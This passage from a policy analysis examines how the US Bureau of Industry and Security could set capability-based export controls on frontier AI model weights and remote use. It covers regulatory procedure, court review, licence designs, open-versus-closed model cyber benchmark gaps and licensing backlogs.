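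BIS had already sent the White House office that reviews regulations a draft with a similar name. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that the office announced the draft's arrival on 4 June. The draft was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Its public description mentions controls under section 4817 of ECRA, the provision on emerging and foundational technologies, but does not name any technology. Lutnick cited the same provision in his letter to Anthropic eight days later, so the draft could concern AI models, but nothing in the description suggests that it does.

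The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 mentions EAR rules on artificial intelligence in general terms. Its three main projects for BIS are a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, a process for copper tariffs and looser controls on drones. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on frontier models, but he did not say when they would come or what they would contain.

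BIS's regulatory agenda is an unreliable guide to what the agency will do next. In December 2024 it listed a rule on AI "advanced compute enabling items" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule*, 2024). About two weeks later BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which also controlled model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the 2026 agenda likewise contains no clear sign of the data-centre control that BIS adopted in November.

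### Six routes to a control

BIS could pursue a capability threshold in six ways, some of which overlap. For example, it usually issues a temporary 0Y521 entry as an interim final rule.

| Route | Speed | Publicity | Duration | Grounds for a court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Immediate | None, unless someone discloses it | Until BIS revises or withdraws it | Constitutional claims, or action outside BIS's powers |
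| 0Y521 entry | On publication, once State and Defense agree | Full text, usually with comments afterwards | One year, with limited extensions | Same as for a letter |
| Interim final rule | On publication | Full text, with comments afterwards | Until BIS amends it | Same as for a letter |
| Proposed rule | Months or years | Draft text and comments before it binds anyone | Until BIS amends it | Same as for a letter |
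| Section 4817 | Months or years, apart from interim controls | Notice and comment on the technology | Until BIS amends the control | Also failure to follow section 4817's process |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Usually years | Private talks, then a public list | Until the members change the list | Only against the US rule that adopts it |

BIS could also set a threshold by letter. For example, it could write to every frontier developer, requiring a licence to export any model that completes 20 of 50 specified tasks. A start-up that received no letter would not know the threshold, and neither would foreign customers. In November 2026 BIS added another provision for such notices to the EAR. According to WilmerHale, the provision lets BIS notify companies individually or by amending the regulations.

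BIS has moved quickly from letters to a published rule before. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the A100 and H100 needed a licence for China. Six weeks later it published the October 2022 chip rule, which told every exporter what needed a licence. No published rule has followed the June 2026 letters.

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must also submit a rule to both houses of Congress and to the GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that even the May 2025 press release about not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was subject to this requirement. The Commerce Department had argued that the press release only began a process, but the GAO found that the order not to enforce the rule was final.

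The act exempts rules that address an identified company and its particular circumstances. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic appears to qualify. BIS would find it harder to claim the exemption if it sent every frontier developer the same threshold, because the threshold would no longer depend on one company's circumstances.

### A temporary entry and the geospatial precedent

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012. The Y is a placeholder for the product group letter, so model weights would fall under 0E521 if BIS treated them as technology and 0D521 if it treated them as software. BIS may add an item only if the State and Defense departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The regulations then require a licence for every destination except Canada, with very few exceptions.

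On 6 January 2020, BIS used the series for software that helps people analyse satellite and aerial images. The interim final rule took effect that day, and BIS accepted comments until 6 March. The entry, 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a neural network for this work, provided that the software did all of the following:

- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples through a graphical interface
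- adjusted the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network to detect the object from the examples
- used the network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

An exporter could check for these features by looking at the program's design. The entry set no minimum accuracy, so it covered a poor program with all four features and left out an excellent one that used another method. The entry is a precedent for controlling AI software quickly, but it offers little help with writing a capability test.

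An item stays in the series for one year. BIS may extend that twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to a multilateral group such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Any further extension requires the under secretary to find that it serves national security or foreign policy. BIS extended the geospatial entry twice, to January 2023.

If BIS used this series for AI models, as Mayer Brown suggested, the expiry date would help, because BIS would have to reconsider the threshold at about the time it became outdated. The main drawback is that licences are required for nearly every country, so unless BIS changed the standard terms, a developer would need one to send covered weights even to Germany or Japan. If BIS classified the weights as technology, the developer would also need licences for most of its foreign staff, whom 4E091 had largely exempted.

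### Identification under section 4817

BIS began using section 4817 with a Federal Register notice on 19 November 2018, three months after ECRA became law. The notice listed 14 broad categories of technology that might deserve new controls, but it did not propose any controls. One was AI and machine learning, with examples such as computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing. BIS asked how to define an emerging technology, which criteria to apply, how far other countries had developed each technology and how controls would affect American leadership.

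Section 4817 sets out a longer procedure than ECRA's general authority. Several agencies must identify the technology together, drawing on public and classified information, foreign investment reviews and the work of advisory committees. The process must include a notice and comment period. BIS must then require a licence at least for countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. The State Department must propose the control to the relevant multilateral group. If that group has not adopted it after three years, the US government may decide whether national security still justifies acting alone.

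BIS would face much less legal risk if it published a new notice before adopting a capability threshold. The government could argue that the 2018 notice already satisfied the comment requirement for AI models, since language models are a form of natural language processing. But this argument seems weak for a capability threshold, because nobody commenting in 2018 could have assessed a hacking test or the level at which it should trigger a licence.

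In December 2019, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to several of the first controls to come out of this work, covering items such as software for designing advanced chip masks and tools for extracting data from locked devices. BIS added those controls to the EAR in October 2020, nearly two years after its notice.

A rulemaking can also end without a control. BIS asked for comments on brain-computer interfaces in October 2021. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) lists the project as still on the agenda, but BIS had withdrawn it by the time Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the 2026 agenda. BIS also withdrew a broader rule on emerging technologies that could threaten national security.

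The Wassenaar Arrangement acts by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block a threshold for AI models. Even an agreed control has no force in the United States until BIS adopts it, and BIS took more than eight years to adopt controls on intrusion software after members first agreed to them. In September 2024, BIS instead coordinated its controls on quantum computers and several other technologies with countries that were adopting similar ones. This approach seems more realistic for AI. It could keep a company in an allied country from selling what an American company could not, though it would not stop Chinese developers.

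### One entry from draft to revision

Suppose BIS decides to use its general authority to adopt the illustrative entry 4E0XX, which covers models that complete at least 20 of 50 hacking tasks.

#### Drafting and outside advice

BIS would first have to choose the tasks, the testing protocol and the threshold, probably with CAISI's help. Its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, could check whether exporters would be able to apply them. Section 4817 makes the committees a source of information for identifying emerging technologies, while under the general authority BIS consults them by custom.

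BIS's committee for emerging technology planned to hold most of its 2 June 2026 meeting in private, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026). A closed meeting lets members discuss classified tests and trade secrets, but other developers can't see which objections BIS heard or how it answered them.

#### Other departments and the White House

ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy when maintaining the control list, but it does not give their departments a veto. BIS usually tries to get their agreement anyway, partly because the same departments will later review licence applications. Energy's view would matter particularly for a threshold that covered nuclear weapons work, and Defense might want access to the tests.

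The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, a large departure from this pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of announcing their role, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. A threshold for models could also come from outside BIS, and the staff who would answer exporters' questions might have little part in choosing it.

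The draft would then go to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which circulates significant rules among agencies. A 1993 executive order requires this review and normally allows up to 90 days for it. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods. No statute requires the review, so a president could waive it.

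BIS's replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule never got through this stage. Baker Botts reported that the agenda first listed it as a proposed rule, due in August 2025. The Commerce Department later described it as an interim final rule, and the draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 was a final rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News. The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November had a different regulatory number, so anyone tracking the original project by number would have missed it.

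BIS must also notify one committee in each house of Congress before it amends the EAR, and explain the amendment. If the entry required developers to keep or submit test records, the Paperwork Reduction Act would normally add a separate review with its own comment periods, although the White House can grant emergency approval.

#### Publication and comments

The law requires the Commerce Department to publish in the Federal Register any rule that binds exporters generally. The government normally cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Anthropic had actual notice of the June requirement because Lutnick sent it the letter.

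Under its general authority, BIS is not required to take comments. It often does, but only after the rule is in force. BIS announced the November 2026 rule on the 15th, made it effective on the 19th, and set a comment deadline of 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centres, both of which already apply to them. Companies could also use the comment period to ask for a replacement for 4E091, since BIS invited comments on all the rule's revisions.

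The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes issues rules without first asking for public comment. For example, a rule amending the Commerce Control List had no comment period and took effect on 10 July 2026, four days before it was published in the Federal Register (BIS, 2026).

In January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS was rushing out the AI Diffusion Rule "without any meaningful input from industry", and Nvidia said officials had drafted it in secret. Both had a commercial interest in blocking the rule's limits on chip sales. Their criticism is less fair for the model threshold, because BIS had already taken comments on the same figure of 10^26 operations in its 2024 reporting proposal. But nobody had been able to comment on how BIS would compare closed models with open ones, or on the 25% allowance for further training. BIS set the comment deadline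 for 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule.

The intrusion-software proposal of 2015 is the best evidence for seeking public comment before adopting a rule. The comments helped persuade the government to renegotiate the entry, and companies did not have to follow the flawed version in the meantime. A capability threshold has even more details that BIS could get wrong. But whether BIS seeks comment first depends on its habits, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) finds that the agency engaged less with the public than usual in 2025 and early 2026. The law firm attributes this to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other causes.

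#### Effective date and savings clause

Most federal rules cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication, but ECRA exempts BIS from this wait. Immediate effect would be a problem for 4E0XX because a developer might need weeks to test a model that its foreign engineers were already using. But a long delay would give a developer time to move a model's weights abroad before the control began, since a model that occupies 2 trillion bytes takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

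BIS could apply the requirement immediately to exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and give developers 90 days to test models before other exports needed a licence. A developer that wanted to export an untested model during those 90 days would have to file a notice.

BIS usually includes a savings clause for transactions that have already started, although no statute requires one. Under the November rule, qualifying shipments already in transit on the publication date could proceed if they arrived within 30 days. Model weights don't spend weeks in transit as chips can, so copying that clause would help hardly anyone. A clause for models should cover foreign staff who already work with the weights and copies already on servers abroad. Otherwise a developer might have to lock out its own engineers overnight, as Anthropic did in June.

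#### Revision

BIS's interim rules can last for years, so a promise to revise 4E0XX after reading the comments might not be fulfilled soon. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2026 agenda still listed a final version of the October 2022 chip rule as forthcoming, and listed the final version of the January 2025 foundry rule as a long-term project with no action expected within 12 months. BIS has meanwhile changed both sets of controls, mostly through further interim rules, so companies have had to follow successive versions before BIS formally answered comments on the earlier ones.

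An entry for models should therefore have its own timetable. BIS could make 4E0XX expire after 18 months unless the agency published new test results and renewed the threshold. This would be stricter than its usual practice, but BIS already accepts an expiry date for the 0Y521 series.

### What a court could still review

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision. It also lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or poorly supported. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the act, including its rulemaking and judicial review provisions. BIS can therefore skip the usual steps without showing an emergency, and an exporter generally can't challenge a threshold merely because the agency chose a bad test.

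Section 4817 is a partial exception because it contains its own comment requirement. The ECRA exemption removes duties under the Administrative Procedure Act, but not those in ECRA itself. If BIS identified frontier models as an emerging technology without a comment period, a developer could argue that the agency had violated the statute. The developer would still have difficulty enforcing the requirement, because the exemption also removes the usual right to sue.

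Courts can still hear constitutional claims, such as a claim that a licence requirement for publishing weights violates the First Amendment. They can also consider whether an agency acted entirely outside its statutory powers. The main precedent is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), in which a textile company challenged BIS's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA ruled out review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The company therefore had to show an extreme error, such as a violation of a clear statutory command, and the court found that it probably could not.

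That decision binds the court where Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit, which relies partly on the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion can argue that Lutnick's letter fell outside ECRA because remote use of a model is not an export. But the government will reply that Legion must meet the stricter standard. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to a "Hail Mary pass".

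A company that exports a covered model without a licence can also contest the rule when BIS seeks a civil penalty, since ECRA requires a formal hearing before one is imposed. This is risky because the company would have to break the rule as BIS interprets it, and it might face criminal charges if prosecutors believed it had done so wilfully.

A published threshold would still make some legal arguments easier than a letter does. A developer could compare its test results with the threshold and show that BIS had misapplied it, which Anthropic could not do in June.

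### Questions for a public notice

BIS could start with a request for comments, as it did in 2018, without committing itself to a control. To produce useful answers on capability thresholds, the notice would have to ask at least these questions:

- Which abilities should the entry cover, and what national security harm would each one make more likely?
- Should BIS control weights, complete models or remote use, and should it classify weights as technology or software?
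- Which test should decide whether a model needs a licence, who should maintain it, and how much of it can the government publish?
- What tools, computing budget and further training should the tester use?
- What success rate should trigger the requirement, over how many attempts, and what should happen to a model near the line?
- Should training compute determine which models need testing, and at what level?
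- How should BIS measure the best open-weight and foreign models, and should the threshold rise with them?
- When should a fine-tuned or distilled model inherit the classification of the original?
- Who may carry out the test, what would it cost, and how long would a small developer have to wait for it?
- Which countries, customers, employees and foreign government testers should be exempt?
- What should happen to weights that are already abroad when the rule takes effect?
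- How often should BIS review the threshold, and what should happen if it misses the date?

The notice should also include draft text and the results of several existing models under the proposed protocol, so that commenters can see which models would need a licence and whether the ranking makes sense. Developers may be reluctant to discuss their models' weaknesses in public, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already accepts confidential comments if the commenter justifies the confidentiality and supplies a public version. Classified tests are harder to open to comment. If BIS relied on the National Security Agency's unpublished benchmark, commenters could discuss the consequences of crossing the threshold but not whether the benchmark measured the right thing.

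## What classification would require of developers, and whether it would work

Suppose a US developer finishes a closed model that completes 30 of the 50 tasks in the illustrative entry 4E0XX, while the best published model completes 18. The entry covers the weights, which the developer keeps in Virginia. The table shows when the developer would need a licence if BIS required one for every destination and made no exceptions. In the middle column, BIS controls only the weights and classifies them as technology. In the right-hand column, it also controls remote use, which may require new authority from Congress.

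| What the developer does | Control on weights alone | Control on weights and remote use |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a data centre in Norway | Licence | Licence |
| Answers prompts from a customer in Brazil | No licence | Licence |
| Gives a Canadian engineer in California the weights | Licence | Licence |
| Lets the same engineer send the model prompts | No licence | Licence |
| Sends the weights to a British government laboratory | Licence | Licence |
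| Lets that laboratory test the model over the internet | No licence | Licence |
| Publishes the weights | No licence | No licence |

The developer needs a licence for the Norwegian data centre even if it owns the building, because sending an item to a foreign subsidiary is an export. Copying the weights from there to Malaysia would be a re-export and would need permission too. The EAR exempt some technology that a company stores abroad with end-to-end encryption, so the developer might be able to keep an encrypted backup in Norway without a licence. The exemption probably wouldn't cover running the model there, because the developer would have to decrypt the weights.

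Customers in Brazil would notice little change if the control covered only weights. A control on remote use would affect many more people than those who type into a chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies also build models into internal tools and automated agents, some of which switch to the latest model automatically. An American retailer whose coding software calls the covered model for a programmer in Poland might need its own licence, and would first have to find out which model the software uses.

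Checking nationality is the hardest part, as Anthropic found in June. The November data-centre control depends instead on where a customer company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which a developer can usually look up. A control on remote use written this way would miss a Chinese official with a personal account, but developers could apply it.

If BIS repeated the exemption for permanent employees in 4E091, the Canadian engineer could handle the weights without a licence, but a contractor doing the same work would need one. If BIS also controlled remote use, the engineer would need a licence or an exemption even to ask the model a question.

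Allied governments would also need an exception. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 and compared it with closed US models, which they ran with some safeguards switched off (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Under a control on remote use, the British testers might have needed a licence for their part of this joint project with the US government. BIS could avoid this by extending its existing exception for cooperating governments.

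Publishing a model needs no licence in either column because the export controls exclude published technology and software. But companies that sell access to their models have a strong commercial reason not to publish them.

### Licence designs

BIS chose a worldwide license requirement for model weights (ECCN 4E091), with a presumption of approval for a short list of allies. The argument for a worldwide requirement is stronger for weights than for chips, because a smuggler has to physically carry a chip from Malaysia to China, while anyone in Malaysia with access to a file of weights can send it to China in a few hours.

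The drawback is that governments left off a list of trusted allies would probably object, as some did to the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop that rule, it complained of tension with partners that the rule had given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The objections might be weaker this time, because those partners cared mainly about chips, and far fewer foreign companies would ever receive a frontier model's weights.

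BIS took a narrower approach in November 2026, when it added five countries to the licence requirement for chips. A&O Shearman notes that the Commerce Secretary can designate more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Naming individual countries is easier to explain to an ally than ranking the whole world, although it leaves every other country unsure whether it will be added.

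A trusted-partner list lets BIS choose recipients one by one. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 while other organisations waited. German hospitals and banks run much of the same software and have the same flaws to repair, but the list did not give them early access. The letter's published terms also did not set out how an institution could join. Without criteria for joining, a list favours organisations that already have contacts in Washington.

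BIS could also approve most exports on condition that the recipient protects the weights, as it did for allied companies under 4E091. This design suits weights best, because the risk of theft depends more on a data centre's security than on its country. But it is hard to enforce. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. An inspector can confirm that a chip is still in its rack, but can't tell by looking at a server whether someone has copied the weights. BIS would have to rely on access logs and limits on the data leaving the building.

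For weights, the most workable approach is probably to impose security conditions on most recipients and deny exports to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If BIS gained authority over remote use, it could refuse the same companies and exempt nearly everyone else.

### What a control could protect

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives the main argument for delay. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. Until the weights are public, defenders who can use the best closed models have time to find and repair flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand,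 warned that they expected AI to accelerate cyber threats dramatically within months. Even a short delay could therefore be useful.

Theft is just as hard to undo, but an export licence offers limited protection against it. A licence can set security rules for a copy of a model's weights exported to Norway but not for one kept in Virginia, and thieves would ignore the licence requirement in either place. The requirement can stop an otherwise lawful transfer to a careless or hostile recipient, but it may not stop many, because developers of closed models rarely give their weights to anyone.

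### How far open models are behind

The value of a delay depends on how soon anyone can download an equally capable model. Evaluators usually estimate this by pairing an open model with the closed model it matches and counting the months between their release dates.

| Evaluator and test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2026), overall, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
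| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), overall, July | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| The same assessment, cyber only | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gap of about four months for open models in general.

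Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. On a public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored higher, 97% to 92%.

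Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects this happened with Kimi K3, which typically matches or trails the leading closed models on public tests but seems brittle in use. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with K3's developer, but the government tests also found K3 well behind on cyberattacks.

An overall score can hide the ability that concerns BIS. CAISI's May evaluation gave equal weight to five fields, one of which was cyber. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 is closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, so a gap of six months would be too optimistic for an entry about hacking. Even within cyber, the result depends on the task. GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's short tasks than on its simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack over many steps. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because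 it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Release dates are also a rough measure of developers' lead. The blogger Zvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts that one can argue for a lead of four to seven months, but only by setting aside the Mythos models, GLM-5.2's missing features and its weaker performance on unfamiliar work. Developers can also use a new model internally before they release it, which would make their real lead longer than the gap between release dates.

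Analysts disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. When DeepSeek released V4, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap and suggested it might be widening. AISI's later figures show the gap narrowing in cyber, but AISI cautions that these figures can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

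### How long a fixed threshold would last

If BIS sets a threshold just above what any current model can do, and open models stay four to eight months behind, an open model will cross the threshold four to eight months after the first US model does. Setting the threshold higher would delay both crossings but leave the gap between them about the same.

If BIS writes the threshold in response to a model already on the market, it also loses the time spent writing the rule. A six-week delay, like the one in 2022 between its letter to Nvidia and the chip rule, would leave roughly two and a half to six and a half months.

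Mythos Preview first completed the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in April 2026. Kimi K3 did so in 1 of 10 attempts in July, and its developer planned to publish the weights by the 27th. An entry covering any model that completed the attack at least once in ten attempts would therefore have separated US models from freely available ones for less than four months.

A threshold of success in half of attempts would have lasted longer. A model that succeeds half the time on average has only about a 1% chance of completing no more than one of ten attempts, so K3 was almost certainly below that level. The gap in writing exploits was wider. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never achieved "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models achieved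 it for about 20 of the flaws.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. That is plausible, because US developers block many requests for exploits, so the answers used to train a distilled model would include few exploits. If so, safeguards on remote use may do more than a control on weights to preserve the US lead in this field.

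After an open model crossed a fixed threshold, the threshold would still cover stronger US models, some of which BIS might have good reason to control. But it would also cover US models that were no better than a model anyone could download for free. If BIS left the threshold unchanged for 18 months after the first US model crossed it, the threshold would cover such models for 10 to 14 of those months.

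The margin over published models in 4E0XX would free weaker models from control while keeping stronger ones controlled. If AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months still held, a four-to-seven-month lead would mean that the best closed models can handle cyber tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can.

### Customers, relocation and avoided tests

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched off its two models. Customers who wanted a model that the US government could not withdraw could download a strong new one. According to the National Law Review, by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

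This figure doesn't show that the June letters drove customers away, because OpenRouter is a single service and Chinese models are attractive for their price alone. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

President Macron's warning at the G7 about turning off AI models overnight is the clearest reaction from an allied leader. It is weak evidence of what allied governments will do, because they have few alternatives. The National Law Review cites a count in which all 50 top-ranked foundation models are American or Chinese. Even projects meant to make countries independent often start from an American or Chinese model. Singapore's SEA-LION, for instance, uses a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A company that runs downloaded Chinese weights on its own computers is safe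 from a remote shutdown, but the National Law Review warns that it may face other legal risks, including under US export controls.

Developers could also move their work abroad. The 2025 rule would have made this largely pointless, because BIS claimed jurisdiction over weights trained anywhere on US-controlled chips. The November rule removed that provision, so a model trained in Canada on Nvidia chips might now fall outside the EAR. But moving a frontier developer's staff and data centres would cost far more than applying for a few licences. BIS could also restore the provision when it adopted a threshold.

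Avoiding tests is much easier than moving. If a high score creates a licence requirement, a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to publish what it finds. The illustrative entry makes its own test compulsory above 10^25 operations, but BIS can't easily compel the open-ended research that leads to better tests. Developers would have less reason to avoid that research if a covered model faced security conditions and routine approvals instead of a likely denial.

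### Whether BIS could process the licences

BIS received 37,943 export licence applications in fiscal year 2023, took an average of 38 days to process each one and denied 2% of them, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The Commerce Department defended the slower pace, saying BIS would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions.

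A year later, WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reported that some applications had been pending for more than a year, although BIS policies set a limit of 90 days. One current and two former employees said Under Secretary Kessler personally screened every application because he feared a wrong decision.

In August 2026, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, surveyed 31 firms that sell to China, and 95% reported delays. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article about the survey, says 82% of firms had a Chinese or other non-American competitor ready to take the delayed order. The sample is small, and the council wants faster approvals. Sales to China are also the most contested, so an application to send model weights to Norway might move faster.

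A control on weights alone would add few licence applications, since few developers have such models and each needs only a limited number of sites, but a control on remote use could overwhelm BIS. If one covered model had 100,000 foreign business customers and each needed a licence, their applications would exceed two and a half times BIS's 2023 caseload, so BIS would have to admit most of them through a standing exception.

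Delays would do more damage for AI models than for most goods because the lead over open models is short. A 38-day wait would use up nearly a third of a four-month lead, and a 90-day wait about three quarters. After a year, on any of the estimates above, the customer could have downloaded an equally capable open model.

Five technology industry groups warned in December 2024 that BIS lacked the resources to run a worldwide licensing system for chips (SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024)). They also opposed the rule for commercial reasons, but the later backlog supports them on this point. BIS has put more visible effort into enforcement. Mondaq reports penalties of about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million the year before, and the large budget increase Kessler requested was also for enforcement.

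A bipartisan Senate bill from June 2026 would reform BIS licensing and create technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Committees that included experienced model testers could help BIS settle disputed classifications. Without waiting for Congress, BIS could write licence exceptions for routine cases, such as those involving allied governments, vetted employees and certified data centres, and keep individual review for the few exports that fit no exception.
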